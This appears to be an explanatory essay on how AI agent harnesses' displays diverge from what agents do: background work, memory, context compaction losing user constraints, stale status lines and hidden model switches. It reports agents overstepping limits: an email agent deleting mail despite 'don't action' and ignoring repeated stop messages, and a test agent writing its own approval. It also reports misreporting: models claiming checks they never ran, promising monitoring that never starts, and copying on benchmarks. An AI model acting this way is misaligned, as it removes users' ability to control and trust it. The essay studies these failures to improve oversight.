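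In Claude Code, the command `/tasks` lists the current session's background work, including helpers that have finished. Anthropic's *agent view* lists sessions running in the background across all the user's projects, with each one's name, current activity and age. It leaves out interactive sessions open in other terminals, so an empty list doesn't mean no agent is working.

In January, Anthropic fixed a mismatch between the number of background tasks shown in the status bar and the tasks in the list. Two later changes deliberately let background work continue. Since February, pressing Esc cancels the main work but leaves background agents running until the user presses Ctrl+F, so their effects can also appear after a stop. Since March, background tasks have also continued when the user clears the conversation. This prevents a user who wants to start afresh from losing a long build, but a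 command can now still be changing files when the conversation is empty.

### Helper agents

The user sees a helper's tool calls only if the harness passes them on. The main display usually has room for a status and perhaps a count, and an error in either can lead to the wrong decision.

In one of Joshi's cases, a helper that is waiting for approval is wrongly shown as failed. The user may give up on the job or restart it, when pressing Allow would have let it continue. In a related case, "Nothing running" appears while a chat waits for approval. That label may be literally true, but it omits the pending approval, which the user needs to act on.

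Joshi's remedy is to record each helper's state as queued, working, suspended, completed or failed, and to calculate every count from those records. A short test can then run one helper that fails, one that waits for approval and one that finishes, and compare the labels with the records. Joshi's harness passed this test, so ordinary engineering seems enough to avoid the fault.

Claude Code has had gaps of this kind. In its auto mode, an automatic check decides whether tool calls may run. When the check returned no decision on a helper's call, the main view showed nothing until Anthropic added a notice on November 3, 2026. A few days earlier, Anthropic had fixed a similar gap in sessions that run on remote machines. When an outside tool server sent the user a form to fill in, the request could be canceled without the user seeing it. It now appears as a card.

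A system can also keep a permission request from going unseen by asking early. Since January, Claude Code has asked for a background agent's tool permissions before launching it, while the user is still there. But the exact commands aren't known yet, so the user approves a kind of action without seeing its details.

### Scheduled runs

The command `/loop 5m check the deploy` tells Claude Code to check the deploy every five minutes. Claude Code can also run scheduled tasks on remote machines. The user may be asleep when a task starts, and an approval request that nobody sees can delay the task indefinitely.

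Joshi proposes deciding separately for each turn whether someone is watching. A turn counts as watched only if a message from the person started it, so one message in the morning doesn't make the whole day's work supervised. If an unwatched turn reaches an action that needs approval, the harness refuses the action at once and records that nobody was there. People then have to do the work of setting up scheduled jobs that can finish without asking for approval. Joshi presents the rule as reasoned but not fully tested.

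A week of Anthropic's release notes illustrates the problem. On November 3, Claude Code began to ask before sending the user's account email address over the network. Anthropic then added a general setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the turn continue. On November 9, it replaced the email question with an automatic refusal of a narrower set of commands, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt. The general setting avoids the endless wait, but the user still needs to find out in the morning what the harness refused, so a run that skipped half its steps should not appear simply as "Completed".

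Users can also miss what a task has access to. Claude Code now warns users if a new scheduled task on a remote machine receives connectors (links to outside services) that they didn't request. Without the warning, someone could schedule a daily summary and not realize the task also had access to another account.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a job is running when it has stopped. A loop in a remote session ends when the machine's container shuts down, but the confirmation message has included this information only since November 6. Without it, a user whose loop watches for failures would take silence to mean that nothing had failed. A line such as "Last check 09:05; next check 09:10" would let anyone who looked see that a run had been missed.

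### Memory that affects later chats

In February 2026, Claude Code began to record and recall memories automatically as it worked. Anthropic told users they could manage these memories with the `/memory` command. Two days later, Anthropic extended the memory to all working copies of the same project, so a note saved during one piece of work can influence another.

A saved memory outlasts the conversation and may affect what the assistant does much later. Suppose the inbox assistant concludes from one tidy-up that the user never reads newsletters, and saves that conclusion. A month later, it moves a newsletter the user has just subscribed to into the trash. That day's log correctly lists every message the assistant moved, but it doesn't include the reason, which is a sentence saved during a chat the user has forgotten.

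Old memories can also influence the model more than they should. In March, Anthropic added the date of the last change to each memory file to help Claude tell fresh notes from stale ones. Joshi describes a further risk in harnesses that put recalled memories inside the same markers as their own reminders. If the harness also tells the model to treat text in those markers as authoritative, it presents the model's old guess about newsletters as a rule. Users may not see the memory calls on their bill either, since Joshi's harness didn't include them in any task's cost.

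A memory page may list every note, but, as with "Read 3 files", the user needs a reason to open it. The harness could provide one by showing "Saved: you don't read newsletters" with an Undo button when it saves the note, which is when the user can most easily correct it. In the later chat, showing "Using a note from March 3" beside the deleted subscription would direct the user to the note that caused the deletion.

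## The conversation on screen and the text the model reads

A saved memory brings old text into a new chat. Within a single chat, the harness often removes text from the model's input while leaving it on the screen. The user may then still see an instruction, such as "keep anything from my landlord", that the model no longer receives.

The chat window accurately records what the user typed, and most people assume it also shows what the assistant knows. It stops doing so once the harness drops a message from the text the model reads, because the message still appears on screen. Products also add text that users never see, so a model can be following instructions that don't appear in the window.

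### What the harness takes out

The simplest way to shorten a conversation is truncation, or cutting off the oldest messages. It is instant and free, but the oldest message often contains the user's description of the job and its limits.

A more selective method clears old tool results. An assistant that has read 200 emails carries all of them in its input, though most are useless once it has sorted them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears old results on Anthropic's servers and replaces each one with a placeholder. By default, clearing starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool calls. The developer's program keeps the full history, and Anthropic tells developers that they don't need to match it to the edited version. A display built from that history can therefore show an email that the model can no longer read, even when the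 product is working as designed. Anthropic's server reports how many results it cleared, so the developer's program could tell the user.

The model's earlier reasoning can also disappear from the text it reads. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why". Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug lasted from March 26 to April 10, and code reviews and several kinds of automated test failed to catch it. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

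### What the product adds

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. Someone who asked for a thorough explanation during those days could not tell from the conversation that Claude also had instructions to be brief.

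Software can add text that reaches the model labeled as the user's, as Claude Code does with its reminders about changed files. When Anthropic's developer kit needs to summarize a long conversation, it inserts the request for a summary as a user message. If a developer combines clearing with a memory tool, Claude also receives an automatic warning to save important information before the server clears it.

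Added text can also be false. Joshi describes a chat whose prompt said a reviewer would merge the model's work, when no reviewer existed. If the model then mentions the reviewer to the user, it looks as if the model invented one. Joshi's own harness told the model to use two tools that were missing from the request's tool list, although the model may have been able to load them.

Printing all this text in the chat would make the conversation hard to follow. But a user who knew about a length limit could ask for an exception, so text that restricts what users can get should at least have a visible setting.

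### Speech the user never heard

A voice product can create the same gap with its own words. Suppose the inbox assistant says, "I found 15 old newsletters, and I'll delete them unless you object", and the user interrupts after "newsletters" to ask about something else. If the model had already produced the whole sentence, all of it is in the model's input. The model may take the user's silence about the deletion as consent, although the user never heard the warning.

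To prevent this, the harness has to check how much of the audio the device played and cut the stored reply at that point. If it removes the entire reply instead, the model loses the part the user heard and may announce the 15 newsletters again. A transcript on the screen needs the same cut, or it will show a warning that the device never played.

### Compaction step by step

Compaction can remove nearly the whole conversation at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write its usual trigger as

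ℓ(H) ≥ α · L,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the most the model can read, and α is the fraction at which the harness acts. Suppose the inbox assistant's model can read 128,000 tokens and α is 0.8.

1. After each reply, the harness measures the history.
2. When the history reaches 102,400 tokens, the harness asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize it.
3. The model writes a page or two about the goal, the progress so far and the next steps.
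4. The harness puts the summary in place of the history. In Anthropic's example, about 100,000 tokens become two or three thousand.
5. The model continues from the summary. On the screen, the old messages have not moved.

The threshold varies between products. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to a testing tool, gives a default of 90% of the context window. Joshi found one harness that compacts at half the limit and another at 85%. Other products use a fixed number of tokens, such as the 200,000 in an example from OpenAI's *Compaction*.

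The provider can also replace earlier messages with a summary. According to AWS's *Compaction*, the guide for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the developer's program adds the summary to its list of messages, and the server then ignores everything before it. The program can still store and display the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way to keep the last few turns word for word. This helps the model continue where it stopped, but it doesn't preserve a rule in the first message.

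Summaries grow much more slowly than the conversations they summarize. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models histories of different lengths. Summaries averaged 981 tokens for a history of about 2,000 tokens and 3,015 tokens for one of about 98,000, or 3% of the original. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed the length. The same history also produced a different summary each time, and the differences generally grew with the history's length, so an instruction could be kept in one run of a job and lost in the next. The study used small or older models on question-answering tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products.

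### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on her email. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox, she wrote, "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost her original instruction in the process (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

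Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to throw away old mail. One included a comment about a "nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

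The screenshot shows the commands and the stop messages, but the role of compaction is Yue's explanation. It is plausible, since a large inbox would fill the context window. The posts Willison reproduces don't include the summary, so they don't show whether her instruction was missing from it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her. It records that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, so it is also unclear how many the agent removed.

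The lost instruction doesn't explain why the stop messages had no effect, either. She says she sent them after the compaction, so the summary could not have left them out. Either the harness held them until the turn ended, as some harnesses do with typed messages, or the model read them and kept working, and the screenshot doesn't show which.

### An experiment modeled on the incident

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the failure. They filled a mailbox with 460 messages and asked an agent to suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and used OpenClaw's summary prompt. Its delete tool moved messages to the trash without an approval request. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and a scripted user sent a message like "Keep going", which did not give the agent permission to act.

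The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them. In one of those 30, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The instruction survived in the summaries behind 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 without the instruction, which is good evidence that losing it mattered. But the 100 sessions came from only 20 compacted histories, each continued with five different phrases, so the overall deletion rate of 30% is less precise than a sample of 100 suggests. There was also no comparison run without compaction, so some of the deletions may have happened because the agent had reached a later stage of the job.

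When the scripted user restated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same reply, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a rule that governs how the system does a task, stays in force for later steps, and can be removed without changing the task itself. In one of their examples, a user asks the system to email Sarah about running late and adds that from now on it must show a draft before sending anything. The rule about drafts is the side constraint, and a summary can omit it and still describe the task well.

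To measure the loss, the researchers wrote 15 such instructions, from "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder" to "use metric, not imperial". For each of three kinds of work, they put each instruction in the first user message of 50 long histories. A judge model then checked whether the summary still contained the instruction. A human also checked 50 of the summaries and agreed with the model on all of them.

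| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B writes a summary with Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b writes a summary with OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini writes a summary with OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The eight methods tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions. Two of them used GPT-5.4-mini with different prompts, on histories of 220,000 tokens, and kept about half. The other six, on histories of 100,000 tokens, kept about 6%.

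The chat figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so the instruction in the first conversation had little to do with the last one. But each 100,000-token research history was a single real run, and open models did poorly on those too. In another test, with 126 instructions that people had written in real software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

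Finding an instruction in a summary doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The researchers therefore also asked the model two-choice questions in which only one answer respected the instruction. Some models pick that answer by luck or habit, so they corrected for this with a measure called effective retention:

ER = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀).

Here c is the share of compliant answers after compaction. The baseline, c₀, is the share when the model reads the full history without the instruction. The ceiling, c₁, is the share when the harness adds the instruction just after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b on tool use with Anthropic's prompt, the three values were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

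ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 23.8%.

The model therefore showed about a quarter of the improvement that a clearly placed instruction could produce. Compaction caused only part of the gap. When the model read the full history with the instruction still at the top, only 65.1% of its answers complied, which is about 36% of the possible improvement. With Qwen3-30B answering the questions, compliance was higher after compaction (59.8%) than with the full history (45.7%). A model can easily overlook a rule 100,000 tokens back even when it is still in the context, so a larger context window alone won't fix the problem.

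Compaction reduced compliance more when the model could write freely and call tools, which is closer to real use. On six of the instructions, gpt-oss-120b complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. Restating the instruction after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%.

### Stronger models on longer jobs

Most of the systems in that study were small open models, and the researchers triggered compaction artificially on finished conversations. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) instead let stronger models work for hours in one coding harness and compact their own histories along the way.

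In one benchmark, the model had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Each new summary builds on the last one, so a rule left out of one summary can't be recovered in later ones.

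The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never dropped all three. These differences may explain part of the rise over time. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Codex about 28, so the figures for late compactions come mostly from the two models that lost more rules from the start.

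Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real user sessions with Claude Code. They extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change or do, such as "don't touch X".

The 81% survival rate in the real sessions isn't directly comparable to Wang and colleagues' 17%, because the two studies measured different things. Many instructions in the real sessions were feature requests, which a summary has to include for the agent to continue the job. The instructions were also part of the task at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into unrelated histories. The real sessions are the better guide for someone using a coding agent, and they suggest that roughly a third of prohibitions disappear at a compaction.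 That figure is rough because it comes from only 44 sessions, and a judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

### Why good scores hide the loss

Over the same period, most task scores hardly changed. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout. But on one benchmark, which involved replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

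Scores hold up because the agent's work is in files. If a summary omits which functions the agent has finished, the agent can check the code. But a rule against using the internet isn't recorded in the code, so if the summary omits it, the agent can't look it up. The benchmark then tests the finished program, and a copied program could pass just as an original one could.

Ordinary products can mislead their makers in the same way. If a company measures its inbox assistant by how many newsletters it clears, an assistant that has lost the instruction to ask first loses no points. It may even score higher than one that asks, because it never waits for an answer.

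The study did not find that forgetting the rules made models cheat. In the runs where models cheated, they started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead models to drop the rule, since a model that is already copying has little reason to restate the rule against it. The evidence that a lost instruction leads to a forbidden action comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' inbox test, which used one open model.

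Newer models may lose less of a conversation to compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 kept far more than GPT-5.3-Codex, but the researchers could not tell whether Opus writes better summaries because it is more capable or because of how Anthropic trained it. Larger context windows mean fewer compactions, but agents are also taking on longer jobs, which require more.

### Keeping instructions out of the summary

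Users can do a little about this. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of an instruction raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating the instruction also helped, mostly over the first 10 repetitions, and the benefit leveled off at around 30. But users don't know when compaction will happen, and few would think to repeat a rule that is still on their screen.

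Developers can ask the model to keep the user's instructions when it summarizes a chat. Anthropic's default request already asks for the user's constraints. The request in Salle and colleagues' tests did too, but the models still dropped the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to preserve every lasting requirement. In long chats, the share of instructions that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, so most were still lost.

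Keeping the instructions apart from the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. After compaction, the harness placed the list below the summary. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived in all three kinds of work, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

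The list has weaknesses. Limits on actions, which include asking before sending an email, survived least often, at 88%. The extractor as described only adds entries, so if the user later writes "fine, delete them", the assistant will keep refusing unless the harness can remove the old rule. Each entry is also a one-sentence rewording, so the model doesn't get the user's exact condition.

Joshi's design avoids the rewording by carrying the user's own messages forward verbatim, up to a size limit. These messages take up little space in agent conversations because tools produce most of the text. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use histories, only 9 of about 120 turns came from the user. But one huge pasted document can use up the limit, and the harness drops decisions the user made by clicking an option because it counts them as tool results.

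Joshi recommends that rules stored in a file be read again after every summary. In a test of Joshi's harness, the rules came back intact after three consecutive summaries by a summarizer designed to lose information. Saving a copy of the whole history to disk is less dependable, because it helps only if the model opens the copy. When Salle and colleagues tried this, no model's score improved, though they didn't measure whether it preserved the rules.

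A harness can also check the summary before using it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes extracting a list of the user's instructions before the agent reads any outside material, so that a malicious email can't alter the list. After compaction, a model compares each instruction with the summary, and the harness repairs or rejects the summary if an instruction is missing. The harness also records what each compaction kept and dropped, and could use that record to notify the user.

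Text should not be the only safeguard for a rule like "don't delete anything until I say so". In the inbox test, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions just after the user had repeated the rule. If the harness had required the user's approval before the delete tool ran, no summary of the conversation could have removed that safeguard. This works for actions a harness can recognize, such as deleting or sending. "Leave my landlord's emails alone" needs a filter on the sender's address, and "be careful with anything personal" has to stay in the model's input word for word.

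## Out-of-date status lines and wrong labels

During a long job, few users open the log or reread the conversation. They glance at a status line or label, such as "Working", "Try 2 of 10", "Done" or the name of a model. These can be wrong even when the conversation and the log are right.

### How a status line goes wrong

Some displays poll the harness, meaning they check its status at regular intervals. Suppose the inbox assistant's window polls every 30 seconds, and a permanent deletion takes four seconds. If the deletion starts at a random moment, the chance that a poll falls within it is 4/30, or about 13%. Otherwise the window keeps showing "Idle" and never changes to "Deleting". In general, if the window polls every p seconds and each answer takes L seconds to arrive, the label can be up to p + L seconds old. A product that polls every 30 seconds therefore can't meet a staleness bound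 of two seconds.

The alternative is for the harness to send an event whenever something changes. This is faster, but the label is right only if every event arrives. If the user's laptop is asleep when the "finished" event goes out, the window may keep showing "Sorting receipts" all evening. Joshi describes a remedy in which the harness numbers its events, so a window that last received event 41 can request everything from 42 onward.

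An event can also arrive but update the wrong line if a harness matches results to steps by order. If the harness doesn't clear its list of open steps between turns, one canceled search can put every later tick on the wrong line.

If the system crashes after the assistant emails a report but before the email is recorded, the display may show "Not sent" and lead the user to send a second copy. The opposite error occurs when the display reports success before the server confirms it, such as showing "Unsubscribed" for a request that the newsletter's website then rejects.

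Two components can also track different limits. If the window counts down from ten minutes while the harness limits the number of attempts, the countdown is wrong whenever the attempts run out first.

### A give-up time that was wrong by five minutes

Joshi found this last fault by testing a harness against a provider that answered every request with an overload error. The harness would give up after five rounds of waiting or at a ten-minute deadline, whichever came first, but the time in its status line was based only on the deadline. In all three runs, the rounds ran out after about 260 seconds. Joshi then replayed the failure, using the chat's own code to produce the status line. The line showed the wrong time for about 230 of 244 seconds, and the runs ended 5.0 to 5.2 minutes before the time shown. On another route through the same harness, the display showed a time 60 minutes after the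 start, but the run ended after 286 seconds.

A user who came back at the time given in that line would find that the job had failed five minutes earlier. Adding "at the latest" would have made the line true, but using whichever limit came first would have been more useful.

The retry count was wrong too. The code that sends requests made three attempts in each of six rounds, 18 in total. The count restarted with every round, so the chat never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log recorded "after 3 attempts". Each number was correct for one component, but a user deciding whether to keep waiting needs the total.

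Some of the wording was also misleading. The harness described a rate limit, which called for a 60-second wait, as a busy service. On one route it reported a model's refusal as an empty reply and resent the request, when the user might have done better to reword it. One command was labeled "timed out" but then ran to completion, although users would take the label to mean that the command had ended.

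### Finished tasks that still say "Running"

A status label can also stay on "Running" after the work has finished. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes this problem in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Software tests printed a final result, such as "49 passed in 10.45s", but stayed marked "Running" indefinitely, and pressing Stop Task or Cancel Task had no visible effect. This happened almost every time the agent ran such tests, with two Gemini models and with Claude Opus 4.6, so the fault is probably in the harness rather than in any one model.

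The "Running" label may have been partly true. Processes named "log" kept using the processor after the tests ended, and the user had to end them by hand. The user suspected that they belonged to the part of Antigravity that captures a command's output. If the status line was tracking these processes, "Running" was true of them, even though the tests had finished.

This is one person's report, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. A false "Running" is usually less dangerous than a false "Done", because the user keeps paying attention. But the person who reported the fault worried that the agent would start duplicate commands because the old ones still looked active. The harm would depend on the command, from wasted time for a repeated test run to lost money for a repeated payment.

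### The model's name as a status label

Many AI products show a model's name near the text box. This may be the model the user selected rather than the one answering, because products send some requests to other models. If the label doesn't change, it is wrong, like a "Running" status on a finished task. Users rely on the name when they decide how far to trust an answer or whether to try again.

Some model switches are about capacity. In mid-2026, subscribers to two of ChatGPT's paid plans could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which OpenAI switched their chats to a smaller "mini" version until the limit reset. Limits for free users could vary with system conditions. OpenAI also gave workplace administrators a setting that sent reasoning requests from the "Auto" option to a smaller model.

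A harness can also switch models automatically when a provider is overloaded. Joshi found that some harnesses record this only in a log, while others show a notice when the switch happens but leave later replies unmarked. Labeling each reply is better because someone who rereads the chat later can still see which model wrote it. If the harness only estimates when an account's limit will reset, it can also report that the original model is "back on" just before the next request fails.

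Other switches are for safety. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, after strong reactions from users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the system switched temporarily and one message at a time. He added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By October, if users had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, OpenAI (2025) sent the sensitive parts of their conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead.

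Telling users which model is active only when they ask is a weak form of labeling. People have to suspect a switch before they ask, and someone in acute distress is unlikely to be thinking about model versions. The system also switches message by message, so the model active when they ask may not be the one that wrote the reply they are wondering about. A notice that the system has detected distress could feel intrusive, but a small model name under every reply would be accurate without mentioning distress.

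OpenAI began switching models in its coding agent before most users could see it happen. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when a request to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky security work, automated monitors rerouted it to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that area. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the switch, and the other versions were to follow within days. In February 2026, a Hacker News user posted a server record that named GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered (*Ask HN*), so the correct name was available, but in a log that few people would read.

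Two labels in the same product can also disagree. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a user had set the program to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's usage page attributed most of a month's 8,558 turns to GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have sent the requests to the older model, or the usage page may have counted them wrongly.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with automatic checks for risky requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic promised that users would "be informed whenever this occurs" and said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

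Anthropic took a different approach to requests about frontier AI development, including work on the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety documentation, called a system card. It estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

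Fable 5 wrote those replies, so the name on them was correct. But the name implied the model's usual ability, and the display did not show that Anthropic had weakened the replies. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was hard or the reply had been weakened, so they might have dropped a good idea.

Anthropic defended the safeguard as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. That is a reason to have a limit but not to hide it, because an open refusal would also deny them help. Hiding the limit might have made it harder to work around, because people trying to evade it would not know which requests had triggered it. Other users would not have known either, including those whose requests the system had flagged by mistake. Critics objected within hours, and Anthropic then told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and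 said it would make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the checks.

Requests about frontier AI development now also trigger a visible model switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The user sees a notice, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so it also shows the right name. If the user has turned switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

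The notice may still puzzle people, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. In a tool like the inbox assistant, an old email could cause a switch even if the user typed nothing unusual. Developers who build products on Anthropic's models have to set up switching themselves, so users of those products depend on the developers for an accurate label.

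### When the agent's own picture is out of date

Even a display that accurately reflects the agent's state will also show the agent's mistakes about the outside world. This is a particular risk for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, because they plan from a screenshot or a list of buttons and fields, and the screen can change before they act.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (October 2026) covers 335 failures in 40 open-source agents of this kind. In 88 of them (26.3%), the failure began with a poor picture of the screen, and in some of these the evidence was missing, wrong or matched to the wrong element rather than out of date. In another 61 (18.2%), the tool's report of what had happened no longer matched the screen or the resources still available. In the rest, the agent went ahead with a step that was invalid, not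 ready or making no progress.

In one case, a status display caused a task to fail. UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that operates desktop programs, was supposed to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where the screenshot showed the send button, but its own transparent status window was on top and received the click, so the greeting was never sent.

In other cases the tool reported success without checking the result. A browser agent called Skyvern marked an action as completed immediately after performing it, without looking at the page again. Another agent, cua, reported that a key press had succeeded before the computer had finished redrawing the screen, so its next observation still showed the old state. A third reported saving a file it had never written. Altogether, 119 of the 335 failures produced wrong behavior without an error that stopped the run, which leaves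 the user with no warning if the agent reports success.

The percentages describe the collected faults, not how often agents fail in use. The researchers confirmed 99 defects from public issue reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications. They also built a program that searches an agent's code for missing checks. It found 86 of 112 known defects in 20 further applications and raised 64 false alarms. Developers could therefore catch many of these faults before release if they accept spending some time on false alarms.

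Sometimes the agent cannot check because the tool gives it no way to do so. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, puts the problem of a lost confirmation into symbols. If O(s) is what the agent can observe when the outside world is in state s, then

O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit).

The agent gets the same timeout whether or not the email went out. It should retry only if the email wasn't sent, but it can't reliably determine that by reasoning alone, so reporting either "Sent" or "Failed" to the user would be a guess.

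A tool can remove the problem by letting the agent look up the actual outcome. It can also let the agent safely try again without knowing what happened the first time, for instance by giving the email an identifier that the server will accept only once.

Wang tested both remedies with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the tasks and faults the same and changing only what the tools offered. In one set of tests, a tool could report success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. Letting the agent check the outcome in these tests reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5). In tests where the confirmation went missing, tools designed to be safe to call again reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

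The benefit of checking varied greatly between models. Wang caused all the faults deliberately, so the results show how much a check helps when a tool's report is wrong, but not how often reports are wrong.

### "Done" and "I'll let you know"

A check on a model's claim helps only if something triggers it. None of the ten other harnesses Joshi tried compares a claim with the record when there is no tool call to support it, though Joshi was working from memory and had not noted their versions. In one case, a model claimed to have run a check that it never ran. The harness's log contained no such check, which was enough evidence to contradict the claim. A display could use that log to add its own line, such as "No tests ran in this turn".

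A reply can also look finished because the harness failed to detect an interruption. In a test of Joshi's harness, the model's output stopped without the usual completion signal, but the harness displayed and stored the partial reply as complete. If the missing part said "but two deletions failed", the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Promises about later work can also mislead users. Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to watch for a reply from the landlord, and the model writes, "I'll keep an eye on your inbox and let you know." The message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the turn. Unless the model has already set up a scheduled task, no process is watching the inbox, and the model won't run again until the user writes. The user could wait days for a notification that won't come.

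Joshi says weaker models tend to announce work without making a tool call, but gives no figure for how often. One remedy is for the harness to prompt the model to start the work, up to three times, and to show the user that it sent a prompt. But the harness detects announcements by their wording, so it can miss those in other languages. Joshi also warns of a version that checks only helper agents and so misses announcements made in an ordinary chat.

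Instructing the model not to make empty promises may not be enough. Joshi tried a similar instruction on a small model that kept repeating its closing message, and in ten real runs the model repeated itself as often as before. A rule in the display solved the problem. For promises, the harness can check its own list of running and scheduled work without interpreting the model's words. If the list is empty, it can show "Nothing is running or scheduled" under the reply, so the user can ask for a real scheduled task before leaving.

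## What mismatches do to a user's oversight

A user who reads "I'll keep an eye on your inbox" and closes the laptop has made a sensible decision on false information. Supervising an agent consists mostly of decisions like this, and people make them from the screen. The argument that mismatches undermine supervision runs as follows:

1. To supervise an agent, a user has to notice a problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, intervene before the harm passes its commit point, and check that the response worked.
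2. Most users rely on the display for the information that each of these steps requires.
3. A mismatch makes that information wrong or incomplete, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from an accurate display.
4. The user therefore fails at a step, or skips it, without knowing.

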